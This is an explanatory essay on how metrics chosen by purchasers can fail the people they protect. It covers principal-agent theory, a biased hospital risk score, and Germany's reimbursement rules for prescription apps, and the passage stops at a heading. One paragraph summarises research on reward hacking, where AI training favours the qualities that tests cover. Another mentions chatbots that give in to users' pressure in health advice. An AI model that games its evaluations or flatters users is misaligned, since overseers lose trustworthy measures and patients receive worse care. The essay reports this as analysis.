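# When the purchaser of an AI safety metric is not the person it protects

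## Who buys, who chooses the measure and who is protected

Organisations buy a lot of software, and lately many AI systems, that affect other people. Hospitals buy programs that pick out patients for extra nursing. Employers buy wellbeing apps for staff and screening tools for job applicants, insurers pay for health apps, and social media platforms hire outside firms to find and remove dangerous posts. The buyer usually wants a number, such as a test score, an error rate or minutes of use per week, to show that the product is safe or works. That number can determine which product sells and how much its maker earns. If it is a poor measure, most of the harm falls on patients, workers, applicants and users, who seldom had a say in choosing it.

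The problem is much older than AI. Suppose a town council pays a company to teach local children to swim. The council is the *purchaser*, the company is the *vendor*, and the children are the *beneficiaries*, the people the lessons should help or protect. The council wants a child who falls into the river to get out again. It cannot easily observe that, so it counts lessons attended. Attendance is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about. It is also an *engagement metric*, because it measures use. If the council instead tested how many children could swim 25 metres in their clothes, it would have an *outcome metric*, a measure of what happened to the beneficiary. The test is still a proxy for surviving a fall into the river, but a much closer one than attendance.

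A purchase can involve three roles, which are paying, choosing the measure, and bearing the harm if the measure is wrong. A parent who hires a swimming teacher and watches from the side of the pool fills the first two roles and much of the third. When the council pays for lessons, other people bear the harm, and someone who does neither may choose the measure. A ministry might require every council to report attendance, so that the council pays according to a measure it may itself think poor. Or the vendor might supply its own statistics, which the council accepts along with the lessons. Whether the purchaser is to blame depends partly on who chose the measure, since a purchaser cannot always change one that somebody else imposed.

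### What pay does to the work nobody measures

Economists describe the purchaser as a *principal*, who wants something done, and the vendor as an *agent*, who does it and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. In the standard models, the agent had one task, so the main problem was how strongly to reward it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks, where pay affects how the agent divides attention among them as well as how hard the agent works. Its opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Standardised tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or much of what goes into speaking and writing well, so a teacher whose pay depends on the tests has a reason to neglect those.

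Their starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and in the model the job is worth nothing without them. The builder has a single stock of attention to divide between the schedule and this unmeasured care. For a flat fee, the builder will willingly work up to a certain point and split the time however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour of care costs the builder some of that bonus, so the builder puts all the attention into the schedule and finishes a worthless job on time. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

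Both the assumptions and the conclusion are extreme. If the two tasks help each other, for example if drilling arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning, the same theory implies that the measured task should get a *larger* reward. Whether the tasks help or hinder each other depends on the work, so a purchaser has to find out.

Real firms have met less tidy versions of this problem. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how Sears, the American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Sears had chosen the measure and paid on it, and motorists bore the harm. Gibbons also describes a firm that fits car windscreens, where this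 kind of pay worked and output rose after the firm moved from salaries to piece rates. But fitting windscreens is a narrow job and easy to check. Gibbons notes that not all jobs are like this, and the same is probably true of dealings between firms and their suppliers.

### A worked example

The harm from a bad measure depends on how much its relative weights on different tasks differ from what the beneficiary needs. For example, the vendor of a mental-health app can put effort *a* into making the app pleasant to come back to and effort *b* into noticing that a patient is getting worse and bringing in a clinician. The patient's value is *a* + 3*b*. The purchaser, perhaps an employer, mostly watches use, and its measure is 3*a* + *b*. Effort costs the vendor ½(*a*² + *b*²), so each further unit of effort on either task costs more than the last.

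If the employer pays one unit of money per point of its measure, an extra unit of *a* earns the vendor 3 and costs it *a*, and an extra unit of *b* earns 1 and costs *b*. The vendor adds each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, at *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The patient gets 3 + 3 = 6. If the employer paid on the patient's value instead, the same reasoning gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, and the patient gets 1 + 9 = 10. The vendor's total cost is 5 in both cases.

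The employer's measure falls from 10 under the first contract to 6 under the second, so if the employer switched to the better contract but kept tracking that measure, it would wrongly conclude that the product had become much worse.

George Baker supplied the geometry. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, had shown that pay on anything other than the principal's real objective will generally misdirect effort, even when the agent does not mind risk. In later work, culminating in a 2002 article on distortion and risk, Baker treated distortion as an angle. Draw the patient's value as an arrow with coordinates (1, 3) and the measure as an arrow with coordinates (3, 1). If the arrows lie on top of each other, paying for the measure buys what the patient needs. If they stand at right angles, it buys nothing of use. The cosine of the angle between them is (1×3 + 3×1)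 ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, and 0.6 is also the ratio of the value delivered, 6, to the 10 on offer. (The match is this neat because the two arrows have the same length.)

Paying less per point limits the damage. The formula in Gibbons gives a best rate of 0.6 of a unit here. The vendor then chooses *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 0.6, the patient gets 3.6, and the effort costs 1.8, which leaves a net gain of 1.8. The full rate left a net gain of only 1 (6 less 5), and paying on the patient's value would have left 5. Even the best rate on the bad measure therefore achieves only 36% of the possible net gain. This share is the square of the cosine, a general result that Budde (2006) derives in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, while crediting the cosine itself to Baker. Tying more money to a metric therefore makes sense only when the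 metric is already roughly aligned with what the patient values. If the purchaser measures the neglected task badly, raising the reward on it makes gaming and misallocation worse, as *Misaligned Agents* (2026) notes in its study of managers' pay.

The first of two qualifications that apply to health apps concerns correlation, which people usually cite to defend a proxy. Gibbons points out that company earnings and share prices rise and fall together with the business cycle, yet a manager whose pay depends on this year's earnings will neglect the long run. Similarly, an insurer may find a real correlation between app use and better health, yet paying for use may still produce little except more use. Whether a proxy works depends on which actions people take when they are paid for it.

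The other favours engagement metrics. The cosine is only right when work on one task makes the other neither easier nor harder. In Budde's example, two tasks make each other easier, and a measure with a squared cosine of 0.5 captures 0.75 of the possible gain. An app can only warn people who open it, so *a* and *b* may well help each other in this way, and then paying for use does less harm than the simple arithmetic suggests.

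Many people know a looser form of this as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. AI developers face the same problem before any purchaser sees the system, because they train it against a scoring procedure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to that training. Any finite set of tests covers fewer qualities than people care about, so training favours the tested ones. As systems gain tools, the number of qualities worth checking grows combinatorially while the number of tests grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share covered falls towards zero. The proof depends heavily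 on that assumption about growth. If it is even roughly right, a purchaser's benchmark will cover less of an AI agent's behaviour than it did of a simple chatbot's.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes unreliable when people target it, but a measure can also be wrong from the start. American hospitals provide a well-documented example. Many of them run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers buy software that scores patients by their expected need. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

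In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used score. They used a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's health in the following year, measured by diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, and separately with the cost of the patient's care.

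Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is roughly an upper limit, because the simulation uses knowledge of who was actually ill, which isn't available when patients are scored.

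The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from predicting next year's medical spending. Patients with the same score went on to have similar spending regardless of race. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they got less care. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in care to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to how the health system treats Black patients, and to how much those patients trust it.

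The team trained three new models on the same hospital's data to see how much the choice of target mattered. The models differed only in what they predicted, and the team looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
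| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. Doctors, who made the final decision on enrolment, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at random at each level of the score.

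Nobody had to behave badly for this to happen. Hospitals and insurers paid for the software, and the manufacturer chose to predict cost, as was usual in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Cutting costs was also one purpose of the programmes, so the target suited the purchasers. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold the software, replied that the researchers had confirmed the model predicted cost very well, as Optum had designed it to do. That reply is fair enough for a purchaser who ordered a cost forecast, but it does not help a patient who needed a nurse.

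After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer reran their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to combine health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. When the article appeared, the new model had been tested and was planned for a future release.

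Within a day, on 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth to prove that the algorithm was free of racial bias or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In December two US senators, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, asked two federal agencies and the five leading health insurers what they were doing about such bias, as Park reported in *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* (2019). The next year Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells its own risk scores, tested them with metrics similar to the study's. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some caution.

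Later rules have put much of the duty on the organisation that uses the tool. In July 2024 New York's financial regulator said it would hold insurers responsible when outside tools produce biased underwriting or pricing, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. That covers the sale of insurance and would not apply to a care-management score. A federal rule comes closer to covering such a score. Its duties on patient-care tools began to apply in May 2025. As quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, the rule forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care and requires care providers to take steps to find and fix discriminatory ones.

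### Why a purchaser might choose better than a user

One might conclude that patients and workers should pick the measures themselves. In many of these markets they would probably do worse.

No patient, for example, could have discovered the risk score's bias from one score and one set of illnesses. Finding it took linked bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for nearly 50,000 people, which a purchaser held. Purchasers also buy repeatedly and in bulk. An insurer with a million members can demand a trial, write penalties into the contract and decline to buy if the vendor refuses, whereas a single user can do little more than delete the app. Purchasers often at least partly share the beneficiary's interest too, since the insurer pays for a relapse and the employer pays for sick leave.

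Holmstrom and Milgrom's comparison of home remodelling with commercial construction supports this view. Clauses that reward punctual completion are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality and so safely pay for speed. There is also some evidence that firms choose measures with care. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of managers at car dealerships and found that firms appear to pick the best measure available, judged on risk, distortion and openness to manipulation, and then use other measures to balance it. The study shows that purchasers can choose measures skilfully, but those firms were protecting their own profits, so it doesn't show whether purchasers use that skill to protect others.

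Measures chosen by users can mislead too. A star rating mostly records whether the app was pleasant, so in the worked example it might be closer to 3*a* + *b* than to *a* + 3*b*. The risk is greater with chatbots, because a chatbot can win approval by agreeing. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests AI health advice with simulated speakers who press for an inferior course of action. Some present it as the only one they can realistically manage, and others tie it to their beliefs about responsible care. A chatbot that gives in might well get the better rating. The paper looks at care provided through a caregiver, so the person rating the chatbot would not be the patient.

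This case for purchasers holds only where they have the expertise and access it assumes, and many do not. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which covers early-warning software that vendors supply and control, describes public agencies so short of technical staff that they see buying from a vendor as their only option. Some AI features reach agencies through cheap purchases, subscriptions or donations that never trigger a review. Even a skilled purchaser may prefer a flattering answer. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

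Judging whether a measure is good requires answering five questions about the particular arrangement, because neither the purchaser's expertise nor the user's closeness to the harm settles it.

1. Who pays, both for the product and for any test of it?
2. Who picked the measure? It may have been the purchaser, but also the vendor, a legislature or the habit of an industry.
3. Whom should the measure protect, and can those people see it or object to it?
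4. What does the measure leave out, and does the missing part matter more to the beneficiary than to the purchaser?
5. What changed when money came to depend on it? The answer separates a proxy that was wrong from the start, like the cost forecast, from one that payment spoiled, like the Sears mechanics' repair profits.

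## Germany's prescription apps and the insurers who pay for them

In Germany, doctors can prescribe apps. The patient gets an activation code through the health insurer and uses the app, usually for three months at a time, and the insurer pays the maker. These apps, called *DiGA* (short for *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendung*, or digital health application), treat depression, obesity, tinnitus, migraine and many other conditions, and are supposed to accompany ordinary care. Germany started the scheme in 2020 and was the first country to reimburse health apps, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

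By the end of 2025, the insurers had paid roughly €400 million for about 1.6 million DiGA, according to the annual report to parliament by GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of statutory insurers. More than €170 million of that was spent in 2025. If an app does nothing, the insurers lose money, and the patient spends three months on it when another treatment might have helped.

The insurers have the expertise and data that a good purchaser needs, but little of the power. Unlike most bulk buyers, they can't refuse a listed app to a patient who has a prescription for it, and they can't negotiate the app's price during its first year on the list.

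### How an app gets onto the list

The maker applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). The app must already have the CE mark, the European certification for medical devices. Under the "fast-track" procedure, BfArM then has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and the evidence for a *positive healthcare effect*. This effect can be either a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as easier access to treatment.

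BfArM can provisionally list an app in a low risk class before its maker has proved any of this. Insurers then start paying, and the maker has 12 months, or 24 at most, to produce the evidence. If the maker doesn't, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. Apps in the higher risk class IIb need proof before they can be listed.

Of the 74 apps that had joined the list by the end of 2025, only 14 had proof of benefit when they entered, and the other 60 joined provisionally. Of the 50 whose trial period is over, 34 have earned a permanent place and BfArM has removed 16 for lack of proof. The remaining 10 are still on trial. One in five of the apps that moved from provisional to permanent got a narrower permitted use than the maker had wanted.

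Patients got 34 apps a year or two earlier than they would have if the law had required proof first. Other patients spent their time on 16 apps whose makers never showed that they helped, and insurers cannot reclaim the nearly €8 million they paid for those 16 in their first year alone. An unproven app may still work, since a trial can fail because it was too small. But a patient choosing between treatments would presumably want to know whether the app the doctor was offering had been shown to help.

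### A free price, then a negotiated one

For the first twelve months the maker sets the price alone, whether or not it has proved a benefit. First-year prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40, and the average has risen from €411 in the scheme's first reporting year to €544. From the thirteenth month a negotiated price applies. GKV-Spitzenverband negotiates with the maker on behalf of all the insurers, and an arbitration board sets the price if they can't agree. The 40 prices set this way by the end of 2025 averaged €227 for three months of use.

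The insurers compare the makers' average price of €544 with the average negotiated price of €227, but the two averages cover different sets of apps. For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the makers' earlier price averaged €552, so the like-for-like fall is 59%. This shows that makers charge a good deal more when nobody can object, but it doesn't prove that their first prices were excessive, because a single buyer negotiating for nearly a whole country can push down prices for good products as well as bad ones.

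First-year prices have ceilings, but weak ones. They apply only after an app has passed 2,000 uses, and the negotiators calculate them solely from makers' own prices. From April 2026, the ceiling for mental illness apps is €599.40 for 90 days, which is above the average price that makers set across all apps. Apps whose main function relies on artificial intelligence are exempt.

Timing causes more trouble than the ceilings do. GKV-Spitzenverband can't negotiate until the trial period ends, and many trials run past the first year. Insurers keep paying the maker's price in the meantime, and the negotiated price then applies retroactively from month thirteen. If an app costs €544, sells 1,000 prescriptions in each of its first two years and ends up with a negotiated price of €227, the maker owes the insurers €317 for each second-year prescription, or €317,000 in total. The maker keeps the same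 excess on the first-year prescriptions. If BfArM removes the app instead, the price from month thirteen is normally zero, and the maker owes all €544,000 of its second-year income.

A young company may well have spent that money. GKV-Spitzenverband knows of nine makers that had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and it puts the claims at risk for removed apps at more than €25 million. Several makers voluntarily cut their prices during the trial period in 2025, which lowers the eventual bill, but most have not.

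The worst case so far is sinCephalea, an app to prevent migraine. It joined the list on trial in October 2022 at €690. After 24 months BfArM concluded that the maker had not shown a positive effect and removed the app from the list. The maker sued, a social court ordered BfArM to put the app back during the dispute, and insurers resumed paying €690. In February 2025 the maker entered insolvency proceedings. The app left the list in January 2026 after a higher court's decision. By then the insurers' possible claims exceeded €10 million, and most of that money is probably lost.

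GKV-Spitzenverband puts the total at €119 million of "economic promotion". Of this, €56 million is first-year spending above the average negotiated price, and €63 million is later spending that makers ought to repay. The total is rough because it assumes that one average price is right for every app. It is hard to dispute that insurers overpaid, however, and this explains why they care more about when proof of benefit arrives than about anything a patient does with the app afterwards.

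### What AbEM measures

Lawmakers added a measurement of what patients do afterwards. In its bill for the Digital Act of 2024, put before the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, the government promised open competition on quality and prices that follow "criteria of success". The act made an *anwendungsbegleitende Erfolgsmessung* (AbEM), roughly a measurement of success during use, compulsory for every listed app. It left the details to the health ministry, whose draft, Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025), listed insight into everyday care as a purpose. The final ordinance came into force on 1 February 2026.

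Makers of permanently listed apps now have to collect three kinds of data for each quarter.

| What the maker reports | How the maker gets it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes and interactions per week, and the number of patients who stop | Records of use | Why patients stopped, and whether the time did them any good |
| Patients' satisfaction | Voluntary questionnaire | Patients who don't answer |
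| Patients' own account of their health | Voluntary questionnaire | Patients who don't answer, and how anyone would have fared without the app |

They add the number of prescriptions and follow-up prescriptions that patients redeemed, and send the data to BfArM twice a year in anonymous, aggregated form. Collection began with the third quarter of 2026, and the first delivery, covering the second half of that year, is due by 15 April 2027. BfArM checks whether the figures are plausible. It publishes them in the directory of apps, with charts and explanations, once a maker has usage data for at least 200 users in a quarter. A typical maker should reach that threshold, since about 690,000 prescriptions in 2025 across 58 apps averages almost 3,000 per app per quarter. But a few big sellers account for much of that total, and an app for a rare condition could stay below 200 for years.

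The engagement metrics in the first row of the table are crude. A patient who learns a breathing exercise in ten minutes and then practises it without the app will look worse than one who spends an hour a week navigating menus. A count of people who stopped using the app does not separate those who recovered from those who gave up. The ordinance partly addresses this by requiring each maker to state and justify how many minutes a week, how often and for how long patients should use its app. Some such standard is necessary because twenty minutes may be plenty for one illness and far too little for another. But the maker sets the standard, and a cautious maker will recommend an amount of use that its patients are sure to reach.

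Patient-reported health is closer to an outcome metric and is in principle the best measure in AbEM, but who answers can skew the results. Suppose 1,000 people use an app for three months and 600 get better. If half of those 600 fill in the questionnaire but only a quarter of the other 400 do, the maker receives 300 reports of improvement and 100 of no improvement, and can report that 75% improved when the true figure is 60%. Even the true figure would be of little use to a doctor, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved in that time anyway. A trial accounts for this with a comparison group, which AbEM lacks.

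Minutes of use per week are still good enough for identifying an app that patients ignore, though they are close to useless for ranking two apps that patients do use. Before AbEM, doctors had no public way to find out whether patients opened an app more than twice. An app that hardly anyone opens can't be doing its patients much good, even if it did well in a trial, where participants often get more reminders and attention than ordinary patients do.

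### A measure that neither side wanted

The insurers don't welcome AbEM and compulsory performance pricing, although these give them figures to use against the makers in price talks. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that it and the makers' associations regard both measures as disproportionate bureaucracy from which patients, doctors, insurers and makers learn nothing. It adds that insurers and makers were already free to agree on performance pricing, so the obligation only takes away flexibility.

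The makers and GKV-Spitzenverband negotiate against each other and agree on little else, so their agreement on this deserves some attention, even though neither is neutral. Makers have no reason to want their drop-out figures on a public website. GKV-Spitzenverband wants the legislature to abolish provisional listing and freely set first-year prices, so it sees a reform that keeps both and adds paperwork as the wrong one. Covington, whose clients are mostly on the makers' side, is also sceptical. It finds it "hard to imagine" that AbEM will do much for the quality of apps or of care, but still expects it to have a decisive effect on price negotiations. That would be a very bad combination, because prices would depend on an uninformative measure.

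SVDGV, the association of digital health companies, argues in its *Stellungnahme DiGAV2025* (2025) that prices already reflect how much patients use an app. The trials that makers run to prove a benefit include participants who lose interest, so drop-outs have already lowered the measured effect, which is the central argument in price talks. If AbEM then lowers the price for poor use, the same drop-outs reduce the price twice. SVDGV also wants performance pay to be able to raise a price when the data is good, which is a fair request because a scheme that can only lower prices is a discount.

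The legislature required AbEM, and the ministry decided that it would use minutes, interactions and questionnaires. The insurers who pay for DiGA did not choose this measure, so any criticism of it as a proxy belongs mainly with the legislature and the ministry. Left to themselves, the insurers would have asked for a comparative trial before paying anything.

### Twenty per cent for performance

The legislature also required at least 20% of what an insurer pays for a DiGA to depend on performance, and Covington reports that existing price agreements without such a component have to be renegotiated. At the average negotiated price, 20% is €45.40, and the maker receives the other €181.60 however the app performs. This incentive is mild, which is about right given the quality of the data, because paying on a poor measure does more damage when more of the payment depends on it. The parties may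 agree on a larger share. They must also decide which results count, and AbEM is the obvious source because every maker must now produce it.

Sources disagree about when the rule starts. GKV-Spitzenverband and Covington give 1 January 2026, while the makers' association describes performance pay as applying only from 2027. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Stabilisierung der Beitragssätze in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (2026), a savings law of July 2026, does not settle the matter. It amends the section of the social code that governs DiGA prices but does not change the performance share.

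Both sides are probably right about different things. The duty to agree on a performance component seems to date from January 2026, but BfArM won't receive the first AbEM data until April 2027. For most of 2026, negotiators would therefore have had to tie a fifth of the price to figures that did not exist. GKV-Spitzenverband itself complains that the two dates do not fit together. This explanation is an inference, and a maker with a contract to sign would want a lawyer's opinion.

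The July law does add a volume discount. From 1 January 2027 the price must fall by at least 2% for an app with more than 3,000 prescriptions a year, and by at least 30% for one with more than 100,000, whether or not the app works. The discount seems to be aimed at heavy marketing, which bothers the insurers a great deal. Use of DiGA rose by 63% in a year, and apps for metabolic illness overtook those for mental illness, largely because of one obesity app. German law lets makers advertise DiGA to the public, though it forbids such advertising for prescription drugs. Some makers also work with telemedicine platforms that run what the insurers call prescription services. A visitor fills in a short questionnaire and goes straight to a video appointment with whichever doctor is free. That doctor issues a certificate for the app, and the patient's own doctor may never hear of it.

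### Paying less when patients stop early

In autumn 2026 lawmakers proposed a much blunter approach than AbEM. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026), an amendment to a bill on emergency care would cut each app's price, from 1 January 2027, by the share of its users who stop using it within the first 28 days.

If the negotiated price is €227 and 30% of users stop in that time, the price is cut by €68.10 and the insurer pays €158.90 for every user, including those who carry on. With 1,000 users the maker receives €158,900, the same as if the insurer paid the full €227 for the 700 who stayed and nothing for the 300 who left. In total, the deduction therefore works like a refund for early leavers. This makes some sense, especially if a prescription service has signed up people who were never very interested. The AOK, a large group of regional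 insurers, has asked for something similar, a compulsory test period for each user.

It would also outweigh the performance rule that the legislature has only just introduced.

| Rule | What the price depends on | Effect on a €227 price |
|---|---|---|
| Performance share (in law) | Results that insurers and makers agree on | At least €45.40 depends on results |
| Volume discount (in law, from 2027) | Prescriptions per year | At least €4.54 off above 3,000, at least €68.10 off above 100,000 |
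| 28-day deduction (proposed) | Share of users who stop within 28 days | €68.10 off if 30% stop |

It is unclear how the deductions would combine. If an insurer applied the second to what was left after the first, the price of an app with over 100,000 prescriptions a year and 30% early leavers would drop from €227 to €111.23. The proposal concerns *Vergütungsbeträge*, the term for negotiated prices, so it would apparently not affect the price that manufacturers set freely in the first year, when insurers know least about an app and pay most for it.

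It is unclear whether the deduction became law. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bundestag beschließt Notfallreform im dritten Anlauf* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the emergency-care bill on 15 October, along with some changes to the July savings law. The upper house, the Bundesrat, was expected to take up the bill on 20 November and could not veto it, but could send it to a mediation committee. None of this confirms that the final text contained the DiGA amendment, so for now it is safer to regard the deduction as a proposal.

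#### Whom it would penalise

SVDGV objects that illnesses and treatments differ. Some patients reach their goal within a few weeks and have no reason to continue, while others go into hospital or develop a condition that makes the app unsuitable. A maker can't prevent any of this, and in the first case it would lose money because its product worked quickly.

Depression is a harder case, and the association might have emphasized it more. Loss of motivation is a symptom, so the patients who most need help are among the most likely to stop opening an app. People with chaotic lives or little experience of smartphones may also be more likely to stop. Of the apps that have been on the list, 35 are for mental illness, far more than for any other field. A flat rule would make an app for severely depressed patients look worse than one for mildly anxious patients, even if both worked equally well.

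Makers of software-only apps would have little reason to turn away patients who are likely to stop early. Under the deduction, a patient who is certain to stop early adds nothing to the maker's income, and one with an even chance of stopping adds half the price on average. No patient reduces the maker's income, and an extra user costs almost nothing to serve. But if an app comes with a human coach or a mailed sensor, a patient who is likely to stop can cost the maker more than he or she brings in. Every maker would also have a reason to aim its advertising at people who are likely to complete the treatment.

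#### What it would reward

Some of what makers would do to keep users past day 28 is worth paying for, because an app can't help a patient who abandons it in the first week. Makers might write clearer instructions, fix a login screen that older patients can't get past, or have somebody call patients who have stopped using the app.

But the rule pays makers only for keeping a patient to day 29. Prices cover about 90 days, so a patient who stops on day 30 has had a third of the treatment and still counts in full. If opening the app once is enough to count as using it, the easiest way to keep a patient on the books is a well-timed notification, and a maker could add daily streaks and badges without improving the treatment. Employers who pay wellbeing vendors per active user have the same problem.

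The rule would also make SVDGV's complaint about double counting much stronger. Suppose an app helps only the people who keep using it, and 30% of participants dropped out of its trial. The average benefit across all participants is then 70% of the benefit to those who stayed. If the negotiators based the €227 price on that average, it already implies about €324 for each patient who stays and nothing for the rest. After another 30% is deducted for patients who leave early, the insurer pays €158.90, which is 49% of €324, although 70% of patients get the full benefit.

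The insurers can reasonably reply that patients in everyday care may drop out at a much higher rate than trial participants. Suppose 50% drop out rather than 30%. Then €227 is too much, and on the same assumptions the right price is half of €324, or €162. The proposed rule, however, would cut the price to €113.50, because it deducts all drop-outs and not just those beyond what the trial recorded. A deduction based on the difference between the two rates would meet most of the makers' objection and still protect insurers from apps that do well in trials and badly in everyday use. It would require drop-out figures from the trial that use the same definition and cover the same 28-day period. The proposal, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt describes it, does not provide for such a comparison.

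### Trials before payment

The insurers would rather argue about proof of benefit than about minutes of use. GKV-Spitzenverband wants the legislature to end provisional listing and to have negotiated prices apply from an app's first day on the list. According to *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices*, an article from the pharmacy news service APOTHEKE ADHOC, the AOK's position paper makes the same two demands and asks that apps meet the same standard of proof as other services in statutory insurance. The AOK also wants patients to pay part of the cost. This would save insurers money, but it is harder to defend as protection for patients because a charge deters poor patients as readily as uninterested ones.

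Makers reply that the demands for evidence are already heavy. *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung*, a January 2026 press release that takes their side, describes the apps as proven and effective, and complains that regulatory, technical and evidence requirements keep growing and increasingly slow innovation. The makers have a point, because a trial costs money, and a small company with no drug revenues may need a year of paying customers to afford one. If the law had required proof on entry from 2020, some of the 34 apps that later passed might not exist. But income from patients who are trying an unproven treatment is a strange way to fund research, and the insurers are right that their members never agreed to be investors. Public money could pay for the trials openly, which would keep small makers in the market without letting them set their own price in the first year.

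Passing a trial does not prove that an app works, because app trials have some weaknesses that are difficult to avoid. Participants know whether they have received the app, so those on a waiting list may report feeling worse out of disappointment, and those with the app may report feeling better because they expect to. When many people drop out, researchers have to guess how they fared. Requiring trials therefore helps only as far as the trials are reliable. The 48 apps that insurers report as permanently listed have all satisfied BfArM, but some of them may not work.

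The most useful part of the new ordinance may be a study requirement that has attracted little argument. A maker applying for a permanent listing must still supply a comparative study, which must now record how long and how often participants used the app, on the same terms as AbEM. An insurer can compare the two sets of figures to check whether the trial's result is likely to hold in practice. If trial participants used an app for an hour a week and ordinary patients use it for ten minutes, the trial's benefit probably doesn't carry over, and the insurer has solid grounds to ask for a lower price. If usage matches, it has no grounds to cut the price again for drop-outs. With this comparison, the insurer would not have to treat minutes per week as a measure of health. It will be some time before anyone can try this, because the apps already on the permanent list were admitted under the old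 study rules and their first everyday figures aren't due until April 2027.

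## American payers and prescription software: Pear Therapeutics and Medicare

German insurers must pay for a listed app while its maker is still gathering evidence, but American insurers can usually refuse. Many refused to pay for the addiction and insomnia apps sold by Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorized three of Pear's products, but the company went bankrupt in 2023. Its founder blamed the payers.

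Pear's first app, reSET, is for people addicted to drugs such as cocaine or cannabis. It offers 61 lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy over 12 weeks, with small rewards, such as gift cards, for finished lessons and clean urine tests. reSET-O offers a similar programme for people addicted to opioids who also take buprenorphine, a medicine that eases craving. Both apps and Somryst, the insomnia app, require a doctor's prescription.

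### What the FDA accepted

The FDA authorised reSET in 2017 after a randomised trial that measured abstinence. In the last four of the 12 weeks, 40.3% of patients with the program stayed off drugs, compared with 17.6% of those who had only the usual treatment. For reSET-O the decisive outcome was retention in treatment, which after 12 weeks was 82.4% with the program and 68.4% without it. Both trials tested an older version that ran on desktop computers.

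Abstinence is close to what most of these patients want. Retention in opioid treatment is a good proxy, because people who stay on buprenorphine are much less likely to die of an overdose.

After reSET went on sale, Pear's researchers used a weaker definition of "retention". In *Evaluation of real‐world outcomes associated with use of a prescription digital therapeutic*, Xiong, Braun and colleagues (2022) counted patients as retained if they did anything in the app between weeks 9 and 12. By that standard, 74% of 602 patients were retained, according to *Digital Mental Health*, a May 2026 review of FDA-authorised products. Only 52% had finished the core lessons. This definition measures engagement with the app, which is weak evidence that a patient is still seeing a counsellor.

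### Few prescriptions, fewer payments

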